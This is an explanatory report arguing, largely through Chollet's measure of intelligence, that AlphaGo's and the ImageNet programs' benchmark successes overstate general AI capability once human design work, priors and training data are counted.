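# Why success at Go and image recognition overstates general AI capability once the engineering effort is counted

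## What the Go and image recognition results were

Go is a board game, and image recognition means naming what a photograph shows. Computers did badly at both for decades, then became very good at both within about two years. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the strongest human Go players in 2016 and 2017. In 2015, image-recognition programs from Microsoft and Google scored better than a person on ImageNet, a widely used test. Both results became standard examples of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and many people took them as signs that machines were approaching human-level general intelligence.

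Some researchers disagreed because of how the programs acquired their skill. Engineers put a lot of design work into each program, trained it on far more examples than a person ever sees, and ran it on a lot of hardware. Someone learning Go at a club, or a child learning to tell a cat from a dog, needs much less of all this. These researchers argued that a high score mostly reflects the engineering effort and overstates what the program could do on other tasks.

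In this report, skill means how well a system performs one given task, regardless of how it came to do so. General capability means the ability to do or learn many different tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for. A narrow system is one that people built or trained for a single task or one family of similar tasks. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same distinction between general and narrow intelligence, and adds that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is.

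### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected*, Go was harder for computers than chess because a player has many more possible moves each turn and there is no simple way to measure who is ahead.

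Game programs rely on tree search, which means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and their outcomes. If a player can choose between b moves each turn and the game lasts d moves, the full tree has about bᵈ end positions. In Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch puts chess at about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns per game, which gives roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, end positions. He puts Go at about 250 moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰. Both numbers are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10⁸⁰.

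The number of possible positions can't fully explain why Go was hard for computers, because nobody can search all of chess either. In his March 2016 column *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen complained that many articles cited this number without saying why it made Go harder for a computer than for a human. His own explanation was the second reason, the difficulty of judging who is ahead. A chess program can stop looking ahead after some number of moves and evaluate the position it has reached. Chess teachers give beginners a rough scale: a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five, a queen nine. In Go every stone is the same. Strong players judge a position by feel, say that a group of stones has "good shape", and often struggle to explain why one side stands better, so programmers had very little they could write down as a rule.

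From 2006 onwards, programs partly overcame the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays a position out to the end many times with partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. They still played only at amateur level. Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying that many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years for a program to beat a top player. According to MIT Technology Review, most Go players and game programmers had until recently expected it to take several decades. DeepMind, which publicized some of these forecasts, had an incentive to stress how surprising its result was, but nobody seems to have claimed that a win was due by then.

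AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, millions of them in AlphaGo's case. To train one, a computer calculates which direction to nudge each number to make the output a little better, makes those tiny changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. DeepMind trained the networks first on games between people and then through self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. One network proposed promising moves and the other estimated who would win, so the search could ignore most of the tree.

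Training these systems takes a lot of computation. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Silver and Hassabis (2016) gave no figure in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's post announcing the program, but acknowledged that the work had needed a huge amount of computing power.

### The three matches

AlphaGo first played other Go programs and won all but one of 500 games. It then beat Fan Hui, a professional who had been European champion three times, 5–0 in a match held from 5 to 9 October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until it published its methods in January 2016.

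Fan Hui was a strong professional, but Koch put him outside the best 300 players in the world. Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 world titles, and after studying the Fan Hui games he expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or, at worst, 4–1. They played in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described each game as it finished. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three games. Lee won the fourth after playing move 78, which commentators called brilliant and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1.

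Two moves from that match became famous. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, estimated afterwards that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, and gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth. People often cite AlphaGo's move as a sign of machine creativity, but they less often mention the odds for Lee's.

AlphaGo's last opponent was Ke Jie of China, then number one in the world. AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in Wuzhen in May 2017 (American Go Association, 2017). It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and Ke resigned the other two. On the final day, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from competition.

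Work on AlphaGo continued between its three matches, so the name refers to a project rather than a single program. Koch described the version that played in Seoul as vastly improved over the one Fan Hui had faced about six months earlier, and by the Wuzhen match AlphaGo had played millions more games against itself.

### The ImageNet results

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by hand. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The contest served as a benchmark, a fixed test whose scores researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people.

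To build an image recognition program, according to University of Alberta course notes, people generally collect labelled images, design an algorithm to tell the kinds apart, train it on most of the images (say 90%), and test it on the rest. In the ImageNet contest, the program had to assign each test photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Some categories were everyday objects, while others, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, were hard for most people to identify.

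The headline score was the top-5 error. The program gives five guesses for each photograph, and the photograph counts as an error only if the correct label is not among them. When a photograph shows several objects, five guesses give the program a fair chance to name the one the labeller had in mind. For example, if a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a screen and a coffee mug, the official label may be "keyboard", but a program that answers "screen" has not really misread the picture.

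*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a neural network with a top-5 error of 15.3% in the ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Margins that large are rare in such contests, and within a few years nearly all the serious entries were neural networks.

In 2015, image recognition systems achieved lower error rates on ImageNet than the published human figure. That figure, a top-5 error of 5.1%, came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues) and was based on one trained person who labelled a sample of the test images. In February, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, Microsoft) reported 4.94% and claimed to be the first to pass the human figure. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, Google) reported 4.8% within days.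 By December, the Microsoft group had reached 3.57% in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

The first of these wins, an error rate of 4.94% against 5.1%, was a difference of only 16 photographs in 10,000. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that a better score on this one collection of images did not mean that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes in cases that people find trivial. The December result beat the human score by a much wider margin, but it came from the same test.

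### What people concluded at the time

The case for seeing these results as progress towards general AI rested mainly on AlphaGo's methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained a great deal of chess knowledge written by its programmers, whereas AlphaGo had learned much of its knowledge of Go. Silver and Hassabis called this learning the most significant part of the project, and hoped to use the same general-purpose techniques for problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Hassabis also told reporters in January 2016 that the techniques would help his team towards a general AI. He had some evidence for this, because DeepMind had already trained a neural network to play 49 Atari video games, many of them better than human experts.

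Koch went further, suggesting that self-play might be the heart of any intelligent system, and so perhaps the key to a general artificial intelligence that rivals human intelligence. Yet in the same column he wrote that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no really new ideas, and he credited familiar techniques and superb software engineering. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three authors of the 2012 ImageNet paper, was just as enthusiastic about AlphaGo but claimed less. He told MIT Technology Review that the same technique could reach very high performance on many other games.

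After the Seoul match, Google was more modest about the result than much of the coverage was. It said the result was a good sign for other problems but one small step, and that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist who had helped train Hassabis, was in Seoul for the match. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that he counted AlphaGo as one of AI's two main successes but said it brought the field no closer to human intelligence. "These systems are pretty dumb," he said. He argued that nobody knew how to build a broad intelligence, and that combining programs that each play a game or sort pictures would not produce one. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* made a similar point, noting that AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol at Go but could not play chess even at a basic level.

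Nielsen thought AlphaGo was important because it showed that neural networks could capture a kind of intuition that programmers had failed to write down. But he thought it was a mistake, though a tempting one, to conclude that general AI must be close because computers could already do logic, AlphaGo shows they can now do intuition, and the two together cover all of thinking. "Intuition" is one word for many different mental activities, and a network that has captured a Go player's sense of good shape may be useless at judging whether a story is plausible.

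Two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a conference that humans had built the program's neural networks and decided what data to feed them. "Machine learning is still 99% human work," he said, as reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress* (Vanian, 2016). The 99% is a figure of speech, since nobody had measured the human share.

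The argument about engineering effort differs from a cruder one made by Lin, a speaker in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a later conversation about human and machine intelligence. Lin dismisses AlphaGo as only a program that its team wrote, on the grounds that computers can do only what people instruct them to do. But AlphaGo's programmers did not know what moves it would choose and could not have found those moves themselves, and Lin's reasoning would rule out intelligence in any program, whatever it did. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such judgements come from people's reluctance to apply mental words to machines, so that whatever task a machine has just mastered stops counting as "really" intelligent.

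Etzioni's version can withstand that charge, at least in principle, because it depends on quantities that someone could check: the years engineers spent on these programs, the number of games and photographs the networks trained on, and the amount of training compute they used. A person learning the same task doesn't start from nothing either, and also practises. The dispute is therefore about what a score shows about a system's general ability, given the work, data and compute used to obtain it, and the scores alone cannot settle that.

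## The inference from skill to intelligence in people and in machines

If someone plays Go at a professional level, it is reasonable to guess that they could learn other difficult things too. Critics of the excitement over AlphaGo say that the same guess doesn't work for a program. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), gave the fullest version of this argument while he was a researcher at Google. His main example is chess, but the argument carries over to Go:

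1. Nobody is born knowing how to play Go, or with a talent that is useful for Go and nothing else.
2. A person who plays well must therefore have learned the game, and people learn games with a general ability to pick up new skills.
3. So strong play by a person is good evidence of general ability.
4. A program can get its skill in other ways. Its builders can put their own knowledge of the game into it, or give it practically unlimited practice.
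5. So strong play by a program is not, by itself, good evidence of general ability.

Step 3 is only the claim that a professional Go player has the ordinary human ability to learn, and could have used it to learn law or carpentry instead. It doesn't imply that Go professionals are brighter than lawyers. Step 4 is only a claim about what is possible, but that possibility is enough to make the inference unsafe.

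Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, says that people who infer general intelligence from a passed test commit the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. They reason that a generally intelligent system would pass the test, so a system that passed it is generally intelligent. He compares this to finding the cookie jar empty, when you can't tell from the jar who took the cookies.

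Skill does not logically guarantee general intelligence in people or in machines, but nobody wants to stop inferring one from the other in people. The inference is stronger for people because other explanations for their skill are less likely. A person with no general ability to learn would almost never become a strong Go player, but a program that a skilled team built to win at Go may well win whether or not it has any general ability.

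The argument also applies to animals, so it isn't a special rule against machines. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of bird migration, an impressive skill that is partly instinct. Nobody concludes from it that the bird would be good at unfamiliar problems. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition of intelligence and treats it as an advantage that the definition takes account of skills built in by natural selection.

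### The precedent of chess

AI researchers had earlier made the same inference about chess. Chollet says that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational human thought, so a machine that played it well would need the same range. As evidence he cites Allen Newell (1973), one of the founders of AI, who wrote that chess involves reasoning and search, complex uses of perception and memory, planning, evaluation, and several kinds of learning, including study from books.

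Chollet reads more into this passage than it contains. Newell was advising psychologists, who in his view ran too many small experiments that never added up to a theory. One of his three suggestions was to pick a single complex task and explain everything people do when they perform it. He used chess as his example, and his answer to why he chose it was "Why not? Or pick another." He also conceded that no task is universal. His list describes the abilities people need to play chess, and he didn't predict that a machine would need the same ones.

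According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the best chess programs turned out to be narrow systems that relied on tree search.

Newell observed that the same person can do the same task by radically different methods, depending on their goal, their background knowledge and small details of the task. He therefore told psychologists never to average results across methods. This supports Chollet better than the remark of Newell's that Chollet quotes, because if a score doesn't show which method a person used, we can infer even less from it about the method a machine used.

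Deep Blue settled the question. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts that Kasparov easily beat an earlier version, Deep Thought, in 1989, and that the team then spent seven years preparing for a return match. He won that match in 1996 but lost the next. Tech Monitor listed Deep Blue's hardware as 32 general processors and 512 chips made only for chess, and put its speed at 200 million moves a second, against an estimated two for Kasparov. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program but little or nothing about human thought. Neither the program nor what they had learned from building it was useful for anything except similar board games.

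Some researchers had anticipated this. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Simon and Chase had compared chess to the fruit fly, a standard subject in genetics. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, liked the comparison, but he wrote in 1989 that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. He added that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the first grandmaster it beat. HiLobrow's *Chess Match* (2010) quotes him as saying it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to win races. He called Deep Blue's 1997 victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort in *AI as Sport*, published the same year.

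Chollet concludes that someone with general abilities can use them to learn chess and many other things. But a team that aims only to win at chess will take whatever shortcuts work, and these need not produce general abilities.

### Two ways to supply skill from outside

Deep Blue is the easy case, because people wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand. Chollet explains such cases by saying that intelligence is a process and skill is one of its products. Suppose an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that produces the solution, so that only the engineer had to think. In Chollet's words, the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes down a proof. The engineer's ability to do the same for a vast range of other puzzles shows their intelligence.

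AlphaGo is a harder case because it learned much of its Go from games. For programs that learn, Chollet gives the example of a lookup table (he calls it a hashtable) that stores every situation the program has encountered, together with the right action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its action. In a sense this program learns, because it gets better with every entry. But its ability to deal with new situations depends entirely on how it measures similarity, and more data doesn't improve that measure.

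In Go, for example, two positions might differ by a single stone in a far corner. The same move is usually right in both, but sometimes that stone decides whether a long chase across the board ends in a capture, and then the stored move is a serious mistake. The builders can fix this by adding the second position to the table. If they can generate unlimited data, they can keep fixing such cases until the program plays well, without it understanding anything new about Go.

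Skill can be supplied from outside through priors, the knowledge or structure present before learning starts, or through experience, the data and practice from which a system learns. Chollet claims that adding more of either can raise a system's skill at a task without changing its ability to generalise.

The lookup table proves that this can happen, but it does not describe AlphaGo. Go has far too many positions for any table to hold a useful share of them, so AlphaGo's neural networks must have generalised well from positions they had seen to ones they hadn't. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the evidence showed neural networks of the time to be "conceptually similar" to such a table. For AlphaGo, this is convincing only in the weaker sense that its networks did not generalise beyond Go. Chollet accepted that later methods might generalise more strongly, but he asked researchers to demonstrate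 this by measuring generalisation directly, since another win against a human champion would not settle the question.

### Kinds of generalisation

Generalisation means handling situations that differ from those met before, but Chollet points out that this leaves open whose earlier experience counts. System-centric generalisation is success in situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation requires that they also be new to its developers. He notes that the second is the same as the first if you treat the developers as part of the system.

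The ImageNet contest measured the first kind. The test photographs were new to the programs, but the developers knew all 1,000 categories and the sort of photographs to expect, and could design and adjust their programs accordingly. Similarly, many positions in AlphaGo's matches were new to the program, but its developers knew the game, the board and the rules in advance.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

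| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a task it has trained on heavily | A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its builders didn't foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
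| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many different fields | People |

On this scale, AlphaGo and the ImageNet programs belong in the second row. Chollet thought in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems arguably hadn't reached the third. He also objected to tests that just combine many known tasks, because developers can prepare for twenty tasks the same way they prepare for one.

### Chollet's formula

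Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. He then turns this into a formula. Without the small labels he attaches to most of the symbols, it is:

I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ ( Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ) ]

- I is the intelligence of the system over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Avg means the average over all the tasks in the scope.
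- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task.
- ω (omega) is how much value the people making the comparison place on reaching that level. It lets them combine tasks with different scoring systems.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only those curricula that get the system to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.
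- GD is the generalisation difficulty of the task, in the developer-aware sense.
- P is the system's priors about the task.
- E is the experience it gains during the curriculum.

Chollet uses algorithmic complexity to define the last three. The complexity of a piece of data s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that produces s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input. If t contains everything needed to work out s, H(s | t) is close to zero.

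Let S be the shortest program that plays Go at the required level, and M the learning system as its builders leave it, before any training. Then

P = ( H(S) − H(S | M) ) / H(S)

This is the share of the solution that the builders have already put into the system. Knowledge about other subjects adds almost nothing to that share, because it doesn't make S any shorter.

Experience works in a similar way. At each step of training, the system receives some data, and the formula measures how much this data could shorten what is left of the solution:

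E = the sum over all steps of ( H(S | M now) − H(S | M now, new data) ) / H(S)

Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system counts. Repetitions add nothing to the total for a system that learns something the first time, but for a slower learner each one counts until it has learned it. E can therefore be greater than 1.

For generalisation difficulty, let R be the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Then

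GD = H(S | R, M) / H(S)

This is the share of the solution still missing when you have both R and the untrained system. (Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) It is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test.

Chollet gives a small example of how the simplest rule can fail. A program has to label points on a line after learning that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

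### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Three systems reach the same strength at Go. The shortest program that plays at this strength is 1,000 units long. Go is the only task, ω and θ are both 1, and each system has one curriculum, which always succeeds.

The builders of system A put in 600 of the 1,000 units, so P is 0.6. A has to see the other 400 six times, so E is 2.4. The builders of system B put in 100 units, and B learns the other 900 the first time it sees them, so P is 0.1 and E is 0.9. GD is 0.3 for both systems. The builders of system C write the whole solution themselves, so C has nothing to learn or generalise to.

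| System | P | E | GD | Score, GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would be evenly matched at Go, but B's score is three times A's and C's is zero. The gap between A and B grows if the scope contains ten tasks of equal value, B learns all of them as efficiently as it learned Go, and A can learn only Go. B's score then stays at 0.3, while A's drops to 0.01.

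Chollet's formula counts only information and leaves out training compute, though he mentions computation, time and energy as things others might want to add. A huge amount of hardware would therefore not in itself lower AlphaGo's score, although McCarthy criticized Deep Thought for relying on so much of it.

### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

Nobody can work out the real values of P, E and GD for AlphaGo, because all three depend on algorithmic complexity, and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute it for every input. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a blog post about Chollet's paper, correctly suggests that generalisation difficulty (GD) is impossible to calculate.

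Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. You could then write a second program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above one million. If the second program is only a few thousand units long, it has printed a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million units can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

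Estimates don't fully solve the problem. The length of a program that plays Go well is an upper limit on H(S), because the shortest such program can't be longer. But P, E and GD all depend on differences or ratios between complexities, and you can learn very little about the difference or ratio of two numbers from their upper limits.

Chollet describes a computable approximation of the formula as a goal for research and says that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. For actual comparisons, he recommends the simpler method of choosing systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, fixing a level of skill, and seeing which system needs less experience to reach it. AlphaGo and a human player don't meet these conditions, because nobody has shown that their priors are similar. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what a fair comparison would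 have to include than for giving AlphaGo a score.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

A common reply is that people stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine masters it, which is known as the "AI effect". Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that every success in AI met "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". He also quotes Reed, who complains that people would think him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, but don't say the same about a machine that does.

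In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year before Kasparov's defeat he had told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best chess players for many years. After the match, he wrote, many people rushed to assure others that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

Chollet replies to Reed that people would be right to treat him and the machine differently, because Reed would have had to use his own general ability to learn chess, while the machine relied on the general ability of a team of researchers. On this view, critics such as Hofstadter were wrong to assume, before the machine won, that only general intelligence could produce strong chess, but giving up that assumption once a machine had refuted it was a reasonable response to the evidence.

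That still leaves critics who would never accept any result. Chollet is harder to accuse of this than many, because he says what would change his mind. He argues that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks, and he designed the ARC puzzle tests with this in mind. Roitblat says that no set of benchmarks with known answers could be enough to show generality, and that critics who seem to move the goalposts are tacitly pointing out that solving a problem doesn't show how the system solved it. He calls for carefully designed experiments to find out whether an ability is general, but he is easier to accuse than Chollet because he doesn't say which result would convince him.

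### The view that performance is all that matters

A second reply is that how a machine gets its results does not matter. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, defined the field in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By this definition AlphaGo is a success.

But the definition says only that a person would need intelligence to do these things, not that a machine would. Someone can accept it and still agree with Chollet that AlphaGo's skill is weak evidence of general ability. Chollet contrasts it with a definition that goes back to McCarthy, in which AI means making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

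Chollet and Roitblat both concede that performance is the right thing to measure when the task itself is all you want. A hospital that needs a program to read X-rays, for example, should care how many it reads correctly. But measuring performance on the task isn't enough when people expect the program to cope with situations its builders didn't plan for, or hope to use it for something else.

A stronger version of this reply is based on performance across many tasks. Chollet cites a 2007 survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Suppose a system could do everything people wanted, but its builders had engineered each skill separately. For someone who just wants the work done, that would matter only when a new task came along and the builders had to start again. The weight of Chollet's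 objection therefore depends on how often that happens and how much effort it takes.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also finds that definitions like Chollet's may be so tight that the test ends up measuring skill at one type of abstract puzzle. This second problem affects Chollet's choice of test more than his argument about Go, because AlphaGo's wins could be poor evidence of general ability even if nobody had found a good way to measure it.

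### Doubts about efficiency and priors

Other objections target the definition itself. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet would probably not mind, since he says he isn't offering the one true definition. His argument about Go requires only that skill without efficient learning is weak evidence of intelligence.

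Chen argues that under Chollet's definition, AI systems would count as far more intelligent than people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This objection does not apply, because Chollet measures how much information a learner needs, not how many hours it takes. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data, but Chollet warns that unlimited data lets developers raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

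Two of Chen's other points are better. He says studies show that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could answer that he averages over a wide range of tasks, and that adults may learn many of these faster, but their extra knowledge would also count against them as priors. In Chen's other example, one student learns quickly at first and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first. Chollet's formula can rank them because it fixes a level of skill in advance, but a different level could reverse the ranking, and nothing in the formula determines which level is right.

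The most serious doubts are about priors. It seems odd to mark a system down for starting with useful knowledge, especially as Chollet himself insists that nobody can learn without priors. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can only do well on some problems by making assumptions that suit them. Chollet even calls people's inborn assumptions the source of their ability to generalise.

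Chollet answers that the formula doesn't treat priors as a fault. It measures how much a system achieves with what it was given, so a system with rich priors can still score well if it solves problems that its priors don't cover. This answer is convincing for facts about Go, such as a library of good opening moves. The blog post's writer objects for a different reason. He thinks the whole notion of a prior is overrated and doesn't believe that human minds really work with priors. But he accepts the half of Chollet's case that concerns experience, agreeing that AI systems need far too much training data and that people manage with much less without having "incredible priors".

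Chollet doesn't resolve where knowledge ends and the ability to learn begins. He says that priors about how to learn shouldn't count against a system, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. But P, the term for priors in his formula, includes anything in the untrained system that shortens the solution, and that can include the learning method itself. In a footnote he concedes that the line between the two is subjective. For example, AlphaGo's tree search looks ahead through possible moves, which is useful in chess and many other games. One could call this a general method of thinking or something the builders knew would work for Go. AlphaGo's priors are much larger if the search counts as the builders' knowledge.

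## Human design work in Go programs and image classifiers

DeepMind described its Go programs in enough detail to separate much of what people supplied from what the programs learned. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) covers the version that beat Fan Hui, which used a policy network to propose moves and a value network to predict the winner.

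### How DeepMind built AlphaGo

The engineers first had to choose the networks' input. They used 48 grids, called feature planes, although the simplest choice would have been a single grid of 361 points, each marked black, white or empty. Some planes showed the stones and how recently each player had placed them. Others counted the liberties of each group, which are the empty points next to it (a player captures a group by filling its last liberty), or the stones that a move would capture. One plane marked moves that were legal and did not fill the player's own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group alive. Two more dealt with ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board through a series of forced moves.

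Most of these planes contain only information that the rules already imply, and Silver and colleagues called only the ladder search a tactical feature. But the planes saved the network some work, because a program that receives the number of liberties doesn't have to learn to count them. With all 48 planes, the network predicted the moves of strong players 55.4% of the time. With only the first 12, which show little more than the stones and their age, its accuracy was 54.7%. Using this weaker network, the full program won 34% of its games against the standard version. It would have won about 21% against an opponent one amateur rank stronger, so the extra planes were worth less than one rank.

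The engineers then trained the policy network on games between strong players from KGS, an online Go server. For each position, training changed the network's adjustable numbers, σ, in proportion to

∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and a is the move the human chose. In other words, each step made the human's move a little more probable. People supplied the games, and with them a great deal of Go theory that the players had studied.

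The engineers also designed the network's layout of 13 layers, nearly all convolutional. A convolutional layer checks every part of the board for the same small pattern. It needs 9 adjustable numbers to detect a three-by-three pattern in one plane, while a layer that linked each of the 361 points to every point on the next grid would need 130,321. By choosing convolution, the engineers built in the assumption that a local shape means much the same wherever it appears.

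The engineers had to compromise between accuracy and speed, because the network that best predicted human moves did not make the strongest player. This larger network averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board and predicted 57.0% of moves correctly. But it took more than eleven times as long to evaluate a position, and the program won only 5% of its games when it used this network.

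Silver and colleagues also trained a much cruder move predictor for playing games out quickly during the search. It chose the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but took two millionths of a second to choose a move instead of three thousandths. It relied on small patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features that encoded common-sense Go rules. They report that this predictor still contained less handcrafted knowledge than the best earlier Go programs.

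The team then used self-play, training a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The engineers picked opponents at random from a pool of past versions so that the network wouldn't adapt too closely to its latest version. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

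However, AlphaGo's search still took its candidate moves from the network trained on human games, not this stronger one. The human-trained network worked better in the search. The team presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

The first attempt to train the value network failed, and the engineers had to work out why and generate new training data. They had used complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, and the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. For the new data, the engineers took only one position from each game of self-play. In each of these games, the network trained on human moves played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network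 finished the game. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, close enough to show that the value network had mostly stopped memorising.

The tree search combined all these parts. It repeatedly followed the tree from the current position, each time choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong human might play, and gradually shifts to those that turn out well. It evaluated each new position it reached as

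V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's prediction and z is the result of one quick play-out. The engineers set λ to 0.5, so both counted equally. This mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that relied on only one of them.

People wrote the whole search procedure, and none of it came from training. They also set constants such as λ and programmed the system to spend most of its time on the middle of the game and to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

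### The size of the team and the missing records

The 2016 AlphaGo paper has twenty authors. According to its list of contributions, eight worked on the search, twelve on the neural networks and four on the system for testing programs against each other, with some people working on more than one of these.

IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that Google dates the project to 2013, when David Silver and Aja Huang began it. Chris Maddison, who joined in 2014, said in University of Toronto's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* that the project had grown from small to industrial scale within two years. The match against Fan Hui came about two years after the start. Twenty listed authors working full time for those two years would have put in 40 person-years. Their true total was probably lower, because the team started with two people and some of the authors managed or advised. But the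 author list leaves out others who helped, such as the people who built and maintained Google's computers.

The team could also draw on decades of earlier research. Silver wrote his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, and Huang was a postdoctoral fellow there. In the University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of Go*, Martin Müller, who had worked on computer Go for more than 30 years, recalled often saying that the field was "one or two good ideas away" from challenging the top players. Like Koch, Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, considered AlphaGo's components fairly standard. Most were familiar to students in her reinforcement learning class at Cornell. She basically agreed with a DeepMind engineer who had called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program".

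If AlphaGo's components were standard, less of its strength came from ideas useful only for Go. That makes its methods look more general, but building it still took a lot of effort. Other researchers had already done much of the work, and DeepMind's engineers had to choose the components and make them work together.

Nobody outside DeepMind can count its failed experiments, because Silver and colleagues published the final constants but not a record of every network and setting they had tried and rejected. IT Brew describes whiteboard sessions at which engineers would suggest a different network, perhaps one that reflected the symmetries of Go, then run the code and record its score on an internal leaderboard.

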